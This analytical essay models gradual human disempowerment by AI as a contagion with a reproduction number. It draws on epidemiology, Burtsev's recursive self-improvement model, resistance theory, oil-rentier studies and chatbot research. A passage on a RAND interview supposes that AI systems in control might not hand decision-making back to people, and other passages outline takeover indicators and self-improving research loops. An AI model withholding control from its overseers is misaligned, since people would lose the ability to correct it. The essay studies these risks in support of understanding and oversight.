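The growth rate still put an upper limit on R. If transmission between humans had caused all the growth, R would have been about 1.1 or 1.2, depending on whether the estimate used case clusters or viral genomes, so R could not be much above one. The same reasoning works in the one-domain model of leverage, where outside pressure can only add to growth. If losses grow by 2% a year and each lasts ten years, R0 is at most 1.2. This limit would rule out more alarming values of R0 even if nobody could measure the pressure.

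A more direct approach is to find out where each case came from. When R is below one, the formula for loop gain implies that R equals the share of cases people catch from other people, as *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* points out. *Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* uses this to estimate R as 1 − G, where G is the share of detected cases that came from animals. This estimate requires neither a growth rate nor a generation interval, and it works even if surveillance misses many cases, as long as finding one case doesn't lead investigators to others in the same cluster.

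If researchers could show that a tenth of all losses of leverage came from outside and the rest from earlier losses, R0 would be 0.9. But this method works only if chains of infection have had time to end. Influenza chains end within weeks, whereas chains of lost leverage may take a century if each loss lasts ten years. After 20 years of constant pressure in the two societies above, outside losses make up 54% of the total when R0 is 0.9 and 46% when it is 1.1. Researchers would then estimate R0 at 0.46 and 0.54, so both societies would seem far below the threshold.

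A loss can also have several causes at once, whereas a person catches MERS from one camel or one patient. For example, an employer may replace its staff because AI has become cheap and the union is too weak to object, when neither cause would have been enough alone. Any division of that loss between outside pressure (cheap AI) and earlier loss (the weakened union) is a convention.

A sudden cluster of losses is also weak evidence that loss is self-sustaining. *Modeling spillover dynamics* notes that random fluctuations can resemble new epidemic waves even when R0 is below one. If five agencies abolish their appeals panels in the same year, the cluster may be a chain reaction that is about to end.

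### Recovery from a shock

Constant outside pressure sets the level around which a society fluctuates, but not how fast the society returns to that level after a shock. The pressure cancels out of the equation for the deviation from that level, which shrinks at the rate δ(1 − R0). The speed of recovery therefore contains information about R0 that the total loss does not.

If losses last ten years, a small deviation takes the following time to halve.

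| R0 | Years to halve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 139 |

The time a system takes to recover from a small disturbance grows as R0 approaches one, and becomes infinite at one. Physicists and ecologists call this critical slowing down, and *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* presents it as a possible warning sign that doesn't require a detailed model of the system.

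A slow recovery is ambiguous, however. A deviation that halves in 69 years could mean an R0 of 0.9 with losses that last ten years, or no feedback and losses that last a century. The speed of recovery also indicates how near a society is to the threshold, but not which side it is on. If a society with an R0 slightly above one has already settled at its lasting level of loss, an additional shock fades as slowly as it would in a society slightly below the threshold. A trend is more informative than a single recovery. If people repaired isolated losses as fast as ever but took longer and longer to recover from general ones, rising couplings would be the likely explanation.

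Researchers often can't observe a clean recovery because the next shock arrives first. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* describes the usual substitutes, statistics calculated over a moving window of data. One is autocorrelation, the similarity between each measurement and the previous one. It rises as recovery slows because more of each shock remains at the next measurement. With ten-year lifetimes and yearly data, autocorrelation would be 0.98 at an R0 of 0.8 and 0.99 at 0.9. Twenty observations would be too few to detect that difference. The variance would double over the same range, which is easier to detect, but larger shocks would also raise it.

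Early warning indicators have had mixed results with real diseases. In *Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya*, nine of ten indicators rose as malaria approached the threshold, and half of them had p-values below 0.05 at some point in the preceding 96 months. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* questions whether such indicators could have predicted that wave. The method works only when a disease recovers from shocks much faster than the underlying conditions change, as the paper's title suggests. Malaria in Kericho took years to approach the threshold. Leverage is closer to the COVID-19 case, because AI changes noticeably within a year and a society near the threshold takes decades to recover.

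### A reproduction number for AI research

The most fully worked model of this kind concerns AI research, not human leverage. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers AI systems that help to develop their successors. Each improvement makes researchers more productive but also uses up an easy discovery, which makes the next one harder. The reproduction number compares the two effects:

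R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how much one unit of improvement could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If an improvement could raise productivity by 6%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 4% harder, R_AI is 0.75.

The feedback takes time, because a better AI system has to help build its successor before the improvement pays off. Burtsev calls this delay τ. If ξ is a small lead over the expected path of progress, then

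dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t − τ)

where v is the present speed of progress. Apart from the delay, this is the one-domain model of leverage, with vσ in place of the decay rate and vχa in place of the spread rate. The speed v multiplies both terms, so it cancels out of the ratio. More money or more researchers speed up progress but leave R_AI unchanged, unless they also affect one of its three components.

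If the lead grows at rate λ, Burtsev's equation can be rearranged as

R_AI = (1 + λ/vσ) × e^(λτ)

This formula combines two from Wallinga and Lipsitch. The first factor applies to an exponentially distributed wait and the second to a fixed one. As research gets faster, the first factor approaches 1 and the growth rate approaches ln(R_AI)/τ, which depends only on R_AI and the fixed delay. With an R_AI of 1.5 and Burtsev's illustrative delay of half a year, a lead would take at least about ten months to double, however much anyone spent. Delays would also slow losses of leverage. If every loss took four years to start causing others, growth in the example with an R0 of 1.1 would fall from 1% to 0.7% a year.

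### Fast progress below the threshold

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. AI capability is measured on a scale from 0 (today's AI) to 1 (the limit of the present approach to research), with artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to match a recent expert survey. The peak values of R_AI below follow from Burtsev's formula.

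| Feedback, a | Peak R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for an R_AI above one. Going by the table, doubling the baseline speed of research with no feedback would bring AGI in 12 years, sooner than in the scenario where R_AI peaks at 1.06. In that scenario, R_AI is only slightly above one for a while and falls below it again well before AGI, so a graph of capabilities would show no sudden take-off.

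The decline in R_AI follows from assuming that progress gets harder without bound as capability approaches its limit of 1. A new approach to research could raise that limit and restart self-amplification. Burtsev presents the scenarios as illustrations because no existing data identify a, χ or σ.

Being below the threshold means something different for R0 than for leverage. If R0 is below one, people recover what they lost once outside pressure stops. But AI capability keeps rising even when R_AI is below one, and only the extra lead from a particular improvement fades. The closer comparison for leverage is a shock on top of a loss that outside pressure is already causing.

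Burtsev also extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. K then records how much each laboratory's progress helps the others, and its spectral radius replaces R_AI. Burtsev divides each row by the difficulty facing the laboratory that benefits, whereas the leverage model divides each column by the decay rate where the loss began, but the spectral radius is the same. Laboratories that each have an R_AI below one can then have a combined value above one, as the three domains did. For example, if two laboratories each have an R_AI of 0.7 and each unit of progress at one causes 0.4 units at the other, the combined value is 1.1.

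In one of the simulations, three laboratories each have a reproduction number below one but share their advances freely. They go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, with research effort 20% below the reference level and a half-year delay before advances feed back into research. Three more secretive laboratories, one of which starts exactly at the threshold, take 6.1 years, despite having the full reference effort and a delay of only 0.3 years.

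### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attempts to put numbers on a closely related condition. It asks whether AI progress would accelerate if outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, stopped growing. The answer is yes if the product of three quantities is above one:

- the return to research, which is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
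- the response of research effort to better AI
- the response of AI capability to better algorithms.

This product equals R_AI if one ignores the delay and measures progress by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. The paper takes the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. It uses 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The product is therefore above one if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

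The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic more recently reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase spread over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

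The conclusion is reasonable but fragile. Self-reports probably exaggerate the benefit, as the paper acknowledges, and that would make the true product lower. But the 9% is an average, and if nearly all of the benefit came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19%, above the threshold. The return to research is just as uncertain. In one of the estimates the paper lists, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that number changes, the required figure falls to 7% and the product rises to about 1.2. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the product again.

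Neither this model nor Burtsev's has a variable for human leverage. If AI research sustained itself but human losses of leverage did not speed it up, R0 for leverage would not change, and AI progress would be a stronger outside pressure. The size of the increase would depend on what the AI systems became good at. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its effect on the wider economy does not accelerate.

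The same paper shows how an outside input can turn out to be part of the loop. In its basic model, computing power is fixed from outside. In a fuller version, better AI increases economic output, which pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. The threshold then depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that includes those economic links.

The falling cost of AI labour could be a similar case. If firms save wages by replacing workers and invest the savings in AI, earlier losses of human leverage cause part of what looks like outside pressure on it. Suppose that R0 is 0.9 for leverage alone and 0.56 for AI research alone, that each unit of lost leverage leads to 0.25 units of additional AI capability, and that each unit of additional capability leads to 0.2 units of lost leverage. All of these figures except the 0.56 are invented. The spectral radius for the two together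 is 1.01, which puts this society slightly above the threshold, but an analyst who treated AI progress as an outside pressure would put it below.

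## How do resistance and institutional checks change the calculation?

Unlike people with measles, people who lose a job or a right may organise to get it back. Every coupling considered so far has been zero or positive, but if losses also provoke resistance, some couplings are smaller than they look and some may be negative.

### The case for resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces disempowerment but none that restrains it. In their account people put up little resistance, whereas past technological upheavals provoked plenty. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow because many of the workers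 AI threatens are highly skilled and may find it easier to organise.

These cases show that people resist, but not that resistance usually restores their leverage. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the two earlier revolts was often short-lived. The writers won limits on the use of AI, but studios still needed writers, whereas the thesis is about what happens when employers no longer need people.

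Slow losses also give people time to react. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique posted online as rough notes, argues that people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and can use AI to help solve it. If everyone is losing influence, everyone has a reason to act, and coordination may be manageable because only a few companies and states lead in AI. Its author guesses that if AI systems are aligned (they do what people intend), disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power. But most people would lose leverage in either case, and the few companies and states that could coordinate may be the ones that gain.

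According to the same critique, culture should correct itself, because people whom AI content exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. In the model, this would raise the decay rate of cultural losses. But people learn from their culture what flourishing looks like, so AI systems that produce most of the culture could change the standard people use to judge those systems.

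### Checks that can fail

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by claiming that influence between systems can spread harm as well as correct it. They also argue that AI may give states so much influence over culture and behaviour that people find it harder to coordinate, and so to resist. Jedlička complains that they discuss open conflict only in passing and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus will prevent a revolution.

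Taxation is a check that could turn against people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that if AI systems ever earn significant wages, humans can tax them at more than 50% and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden onto the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on a state payment has nothing to fall back on if the state withdraws it. The tax therefore protects people only if they have some other power over the government.

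Sahoo is more pessimistic about checks and argues that a formal right to contest AI decisions would not be enough. In Sahoo's view, institutions that treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will remove it, and then nobody will be able to contest their decisions. But institutions already keep many expensive human steps, such as appeals and jury trials, because the law requires them. Sahoo would have to show that legislatures and courts will stop requiring them.

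Another objection is that Kulveit and colleagues may be too generous in assuming that societies today serve human preferences fairly well. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy issues in the United States between 1981 and 2002. They found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. This finding describes how much influence citizens had, not whether it was declining, so it can't show that a spiral had already begun. But it does weaken the argument from resistance, because people would have to resist through institutions that already responded poorly to them before AI arrived.

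### What provokes people to act?

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, gives a formal condition for one person to join a revolt:

β_p δ_p^τ w(p) v(G) > λ(L + κ)^β

On the left, v(G) is how much she values what everyone would gain. That value shrinks because the gain may be far off, the revolt may fail, and her own participation is unlikely to decide the outcome. The factors β_p and δ_p, which are unrelated to the β and δ used for spread and repair, discount the gain over a delay of τ. The term p combines the chance that the revolt succeeds with the chance that her participation is decisive, which is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the population. On the right are what she could lose, L, and the cost of taking part, κ. The factor λ, about 2.25, reflects the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

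People compare their consumption with what they are used to. According to *Crisis without Collapse*, a large enough permanent fall opens a window for revolt, which later closes. A gradual fall of the same size may never open one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people revolt when consumption is more than 10 points below what they are used to, and each year they get used to a quarter of the gap. A sudden fall of 20 points opens the window for just under three years. The same fall spread evenly over 20 years never opens it, because the gap never exceeds 4 points. In the case Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, consumption doesn't fall at all, so this kind of window wouldn't open.

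People may also resist because they feel that someone is taking away a freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the #Keep4o campaign, in which users protested against OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to make claims about rights or fair procedure (95% confidence interval: 1.28 to 2.68). This is weak evidence of cause, since people who write about rights tend to mention choice anyway. These users were also defending an AI system they were attached to, so reactance can protect dependence on AI as well as oppose it. The study also cites earlier experiments in which people often resisted an openly coercive threat more strongly than the same constraint when it arose passively, as most losses do in the gradual disempowerment thesis.

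More protest does not always mean more leverage. *Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (2026) models strikes at institutions where some of the staff keep working. Their work discourages the strikers directly, but it also reduces the disruption, so the institution responds less to the strike. If the second effect is stronger, keeping the institution running can prolong the strike. AI systems that cover for strikers could also prolong strikes this way, and a series of long strikes might then reflect the workers' weakness.

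Protest can spread by itself. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) cites a theory in which each protest leads to more, because people copy one another and each participant risks less as numbers grow. In the last phase of that revolution, repression seemed to stop deterring protesters and instead provoke more resistance. So resistance may have its own reproduction number, and repression could raise it.

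But failed uprisings can leave people worse off. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) presents a network model, based on the Tunisian uprising, in which a large share of the population becomes active quite suddenly when pressures such as economic hardship pass a threshold. By then people have formed new connections, so a return to the old conditions may not restore calm. The study relates this to governments becoming more oppressive after an uprising than before. Jedlička grants that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. When economic losses provoke such a revolt, they end up causing political losses, so the coupling is again positive.

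### How much resistance is enough?

In the three-domain example, couplings of 0.8 between domains give an R0 of 1.2. If workers who lose their jobs organise, the coupling from economic to political loss should include only the net effect of the job losses and the organising.

| Net political loss per unit of economic loss | R0 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.03 |
| 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 |
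| 0 | 0.40 |

Resistance has to cancel about 58% of this coupling to bring R0 down to one. Examples of revolts and strikes therefore can't settle the argument in Jedlička's favor. Jedlička would need evidence of how much leverage people regained for each unit they had lost. Kulveit and colleagues would need evidence that this amount is small, or that AI is reducing it. Neither side offers such a measurement.

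Resistance may also begin only after losses have become large, and then it has no effect on R0. Suppose that in Society B from the one-domain model, where R0 is 1.25, the decay rate is δ(1 + 3x) instead of δ. People now repair losses 2.5 times as fast when half of their leverage is gone. A small loss still grows, but it levels off at 6% instead of 20%. This is the reverse of the trap, where repair weakens as losses mount. Much of the dispute is about which of the two happens, and that could differ between a country with strong unions and one with an effective secret police.

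### Resistance as a negative coupling

Now suppose resistance is so effective that each unit of economic loss raises political leverage by 0.8 units. K then has a negative entry.

| Further loss in | From economic loss | From political loss | From cultural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Politics | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Culture | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A negative loss is a gain above the baseline. In this linear model the coupling also works in reverse, so people with unusually high economic leverage lose political leverage, perhaps because they stop following politics.

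Each eigenvalue is 0.4 plus a cube root of the product of the three couplings between domains. That product is now −0.512, which has one real cube root and two complex ones, so the eigenvalues are

−0.4 and 0.8 ± 0.69i

The absolute value of the complex pair is √(0.8² + 0.69²), or 1.06. This is the spectral radius, and if it were still R0, losses would sustain themselves. But the differential equations give a different answer. If the decay rate is 0.2 in every domain, each eigenvalue λ of K corresponds to a growth rate of 0.2(λ − 1), which gives

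−0.28 and −0.04 ± 0.14i

The real parts are the rates at which disturbances grow or shrink. All of them are negative, so disturbances shrink. The imaginary parts make leverage swing above and below its baseline, peaking about every 45 years. Each swing is about 84% smaller than the one before. After one unit of economic loss, leverage changes as follows.

| Years | Economic loss | Political loss | Cultural loss |
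|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| 20 | −0.28 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 30 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

With the original coupling of +0.8, the total loss would instead have grown by 4% a year.

The spectral radius is misleading here because it measures growth from one generation of losses and gains to the next, while in real time the generations overlap. The swings grow by 6% per generation, but later gains arrive while earlier losses still exist, so the two partly cancel. This cancellation can't happen when every coupling is zero or positive, which is the case that the theorem of van den Driessche and Watmough covers. With a negative coupling, one has to determine stability from the real parts of the eigenvalues of the full system, F − V.

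A circuit that opposes losses can be much stronger than one that reinforces them before it becomes unstable. With equal decay rates, a society with three positive couplings between domains crosses the threshold when those couplings reach 0.6, but if one of them is negative, they must reach 1.2 in size. Beyond that point, the society swings back and forth, and each reaction overshoots by more than the last.

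The spectral radius can also falsely indicate that a society will recover. Suppose each unit of economic loss causes 1.2 units of further economic loss but raises political leverage by 0.5, and each unit of political leverage gained restores one unit of economic leverage. The spectral radius is 0.71, which is below one, and the society does recover if losses in both domains last equally long. But if economic losses last one year and political changes last ten, economic and political leverage swing up and down, and the swings grow by 5% a year. The political response is strong enough, but economic losses multiply before it takes effect.

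A second negative coupling can cancel the effect of the first. Suppose the government in the three-domain example responds to people's new political leverage with censorship, so that each unit of political gain causes 0.8 units of cultural loss. The product of the couplings is positive again, and economic and cultural losses grow by 4% a year, as they did without any resistance. Political leverage keeps rising in this linear version, which shows that gains in one domain may not be enough to stop losses in the others.

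### Losses that matter only together

K measures what a single loss causes, but some losses may have no effect until several coincide. Sociologists use the term complex contagion for behaviour that spreads to people only after they encounter it from more than one source. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagines 100 people who will each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2, the average would rise by just 0.01, but only one person would riot.

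The abolition of human appeals panels could spread through a hundred agencies if each abolishes its own once enough others have done so. Resistance could spread in the same way, which makes a revolt hard to predict from average discontent.

Pure complex contagion can produce a trap even when R0 is zero. If new losses require pairs of existing ones, the one-domain model becomes

dx/dt = βx²(1 − x) − δx

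A very small loss then causes almost no further loss, because x² is far smaller than x. But if β is five times δ, a loss above 28% grows until it reaches 72%. Iacopini and colleagues' model of social contagion combines this kind of spread with the ordinary kind, so its R0 is not zero.

Complex contagion can also reverse the effect of extra links. In *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, Watts (2002) has each member change once a set fraction of its neighbours has changed. Suppose an institution gives way when at least 18% of its neighbours have. On a large random network where everyone has five links, one neighbour is 20%, so each loss after the first causes four more. Where everyone has six, one neighbour is only 17%, so a single loss causes no others. Under the eigenvalue rule, extra links can only make a society more vulnerable. Here the sixth link protects it from single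 losses, though several at once could still spread.

### The unit of a loss

Measles can be counted in infected people, but a loss of leverage has no such natural unit. An analyst could measure it in points of labour's share of GDP, lost rights of appeal or hours of attention. If the analyst makes the unit of economic loss ten times smaller in the example with an R0 of 1.2, one unit of cultural loss causes 8 units of economic loss instead of 0.8, and one unit of economic loss causes 0.08 units of political loss instead of 0.8. The factor of ten cancels around the circuit, so R0 is still 1.2.

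This works for any change of units. If the diagonal matrix D contains the conversion factors, the new matrix is DKD⁻¹. Whenever Kv = λv, the new matrix turns Dv into λDv, so the eigenvalues are unchanged. Self-couplings are unchanged too, because each relates a domain to itself.

Comparisons between domains do depend on the units. In the new units, a unit of cultural loss causes 8.4 units of total loss and a unit of economic loss causes only 0.48, although the society hasn't changed. In the earlier example, the finding that a cultural loss did twice as much damage as an economic one also depended on the units. To claim that culture matters most, one needs a reason to treat a particular cultural loss as equal in size to a particular economic loss.

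Redefining the domains, by contrast, can change R0 itself. In the two-domain example adapted from Brouwer, one unit of political loss causes 0.8 units of further political loss and 0.4 units of economic loss, while one unit of economic loss causes 0.7 units of further economic loss. R0 is 0.8. If an analyst merges the two domains and counts how much further loss the average unit causes, the result depends on the mix of political and economic losses present.

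| Mix of existing losses | Further loss per unit in the merged domain |
|---|---|
| All political | 1.20 |
| Half political, half economic | 0.95 |
| One political to four economic | 0.80 |
| All economic | 0.70 |

Only the third row matches the true R0, because the losses settle into that mix. An analyst who studied the early years of a political crisis would get 1.2 and conclude that the losses sustain themselves, when they actually fade.

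Merging the two domains also makes the result depend on the choice of units again. If the unit of economic loss is ten times smaller, a unit of political loss causes 0.8 units of political loss and 4 of economic loss, and the first row sums to 4.8. To add the two domains, the analyst has to decide how much economic leverage is worth one unit of political leverage.

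## What evidence could supply the coupling strengths?

All the couplings used so far are invented. To replace one with a measurement, a researcher needs a measure of leverage in both domains, the yearly rate at which loss in the first domain causes loss in the second, and the average lifetime of a loss in the first. The entry of K is the rate multiplied by the lifetime.

Studies seldom report such a rate. They usually report a level, such as how much democracy a country has lost some years after an economic change. Suppose each unit of economic loss causes 0.1 units of political loss a year, economic losses last five years and political losses last 20. The entry of K is then 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. But if a country permanently loses one economic unit, political loss builds up until it reaches 0.1 × 20, or two units, when people repair it as fast as it appears. A researcher who used that level as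 the coupling would overstate the coupling fourfold. The two figures agree only if losses in both domains last equally long.

### Who can decide?

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measures of human decision-making power. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

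A hypothetical panel of five people decides benefit appeals by majority vote. It has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible set of three members. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of humans only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
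| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The minimal size stays at three, so only the composition shows the change, and it can be read in two ways. If leverage means that humans can decide without an AI system's agreement, they lose 60% of it with the first AI seat and have none left after the third. If leverage means that AI systems cannot decide without a human, people lose nothing until the third seat and lose the most with the fifth. Choosing between these readings is a bigger problem than choosing units, because a change of units leaves R0 unchanged, while no fixed factor converts one reading into the other. An analyst has to pick a reading before estimating any coupling.

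Moon and Boudreaux distinguish three ways in which AI erodes human agency. Humans can drop out of a decision, AI systems can join the group that decides (as in the table), or AI can control the agenda by shaping which options people see. If an AI system draws up the shortlist for five human panel members, the votes still look like the first row of the table, so the analyst would also have to record who can add options to the shortlist.

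In the end state of their model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator also fits that description, so one has to check who is in the coalition before blaming AI.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, mentions indicators that would be easier to collect: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI system handles. Override rates are hard to interpret because they fall both when people stop checking the AI system's work and when the system improves and there is less to correct. To separate the two, an organisation could insert some recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many its staff reject.

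The same interview gives three reasons why people might not recover their agency: AI systems in control might not hand it back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. All three bear on how long a loss lasts. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would be a first step towards estimating a decay rate. However, their metrics describe the state of each domain separately, so they could supply the x's in the model of contagious loss but not the β's.

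### When the state has other income

Rentier states are a good place to look for a causal effect because countries have gained and lost oil income at many different times. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil and gas production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. They measured democracy with an index of fair elections, voting rights and freedom of expression and association, which runs from 0 to 1 but is reported below in points out of 100. They tracked how each country's score changed relative to its peak year, adjusting for permanent differences between countries and for the average trend among oil producers.

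The scores followed that trend until the peak, then rose above it, by about 9 points after 15 years. In the countries that peaked after 1980, the rise was about 13 points. Ten years after the peak, total government revenue had fallen by about 10% of GDP. Pro-democracy protests and competitive elections became more common around the peak, but state violence didn't decline until about ten years later. The order of events fits the idea that governments with less money of their own have to give citizens more say, although something else around the peak could have contributed.

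Political scientists have disputed for years whether dependence on oil or minerals damages democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2008) looked at changes within countries instead of differences between them, and found no association between the two. In the version published in 2011, they argued that reliance on natural resources is not random, so unmeasured differences between countries could explain the earlier results.

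Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the nationalisations of the 1970s, when governments took over income that foreign oil companies had kept.

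Their reply is persuasive, because hardly any government collected much money from oil for most of the two centuries in the data. But Andersen and Ross also wrote the 2022 study with Hamang, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

The history suggests that the rentier effect depends on who receives the money. Oil income had little visible effect on democracy while companies kept most of it. The effect could likewise be weak for AI if companies keep most of the income, and could become stronger once governments tax AI heavily or own it. Companies might still use the money to gain political influence, but that would be a different coupling, which the oil studies don't measure.

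### From oil to an entry of K

The 2022 study gives both an effect and a time scale, so we can try to estimate the entry for political loss caused by economic loss from it. Let one unit of economic loss be 1% of GDP in state income that doesn't depend on citizens' work, and one unit of political loss be one point of the democracy score. The calculation needs these assumptions.

- Income from AI affects a government in the same way as income from oil.
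- The effect is the same in both directions, so people lose as much democracy when this income rises as they gained when it fell.
- It is the same in established democracies as in these countries, whose average score was only 37.
- The whole democratic gain came from the fall in revenue.
- Revenue fell evenly for ten years, by 10% of GDP in total, and then stayed level.
- People kept their democratic gains for the full 15 years, and those gains didn't cause others.
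- An economic loss lasts ten years on average.

Revenue was then lower by an average of 5% of GDP for ten years and by 10% for another five, which adds up to (5 × 10) + (10 × 5) = 100. Dividing nine points of democracy by 100 gives a rate of 0.09 a year, and multiplying that rate by a lifetime of ten years gives an entry of 0.9.

| Changed assumption | Entry of K |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| An economic loss lasts five years | 0.45 |
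| Revenue fell by 20% of GDP | 0.45 |
| Democracy rose by 13 points, as it did after 1980 | 1.30 |
| Political changes last ten years on average | 1.46 |
| Revenue fell by 5% of GDP | 1.80 |

The revenue estimate is the least certain number in the calculation. It is only borderline significant, so the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from almost zero to about 20% of GDP. Because the calculation divides by this estimate, the entry could be from half as large to many times larger.

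R0 also depends on the return path, which is how much a loss of democracy adds to the state's independent income, so an entry of 0.9 doesn't imply that R0 is near one. With only these two domains and self-couplings of 0.4, R0 reaches one when each lost point of democracy adds 0.4% of GDP to that income over the lifetime of the loss. For oil the return path is probably weak, because restricting elections doesn't increase a country's oil reserves. It might be stronger for AI. A government that worries less about voters may find it easier to replace public employees or take a stake in an AI company, and either could make it even less dependent on its citizens. The evidence from oil can therefore help estimate how independent income affects democracy, but not how strong the return path would be for AI.

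### Votes, newspapers and political money

Other entries would need studies with a similar design. To estimate the effect of automation on politics, for example, a researcher could compare regions where firms replaced workers at different speeds. The study would need to measure whether governments became less responsive to the affected workers, because the coupling depends on that. Party switching would be the wrong outcome to measure, because workers who switch parties still have political leverage and are using it differently.

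The closure of a local newspaper could show how a cultural loss causes a political one. If fewer people vote or stand for office afterwards, residents have less influence over their local government. But a town's decline may cause it to lose both its newspaper and its voters, so researchers would need closures caused by something outside the town, such as the bankruptcy of a distant owner.

Political spending by AI companies is easy to add up where the law requires disclosure, but the total measures only their effort to influence policy. To fill in an entry of K, we would need to estimate how much policy changed because of the money that came from replacing workers.

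### Conversations with AI

Research on chatbots offers some evidence about culture. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The classifier also checked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because few people who regret an AI system's advice return to the same conversation to say so.

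These figures show how common a problem is but not what it leads to. The closest evidence for a self-coupling is that most conversations where beliefs were at risk escalated, with users seeking validation, receiving it and building on it. Most conversations where users handed over value judgments or actions stayed at the same level. Nobody followed the users afterwards, so it is unclear whether one such conversation makes the next more likely.

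The prevalence of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The mix of people who gave ratings may have changed, so the rise can't be used as a growth rate to infer R0.

Disempowerment in this study means having false beliefs, or making judgments or acting in ways that don't fit one's own values. This also differs from a loss of leverage, since politicians still need the votes of people with false beliefs, and someone who understands her situation perfectly may have no influence over it.

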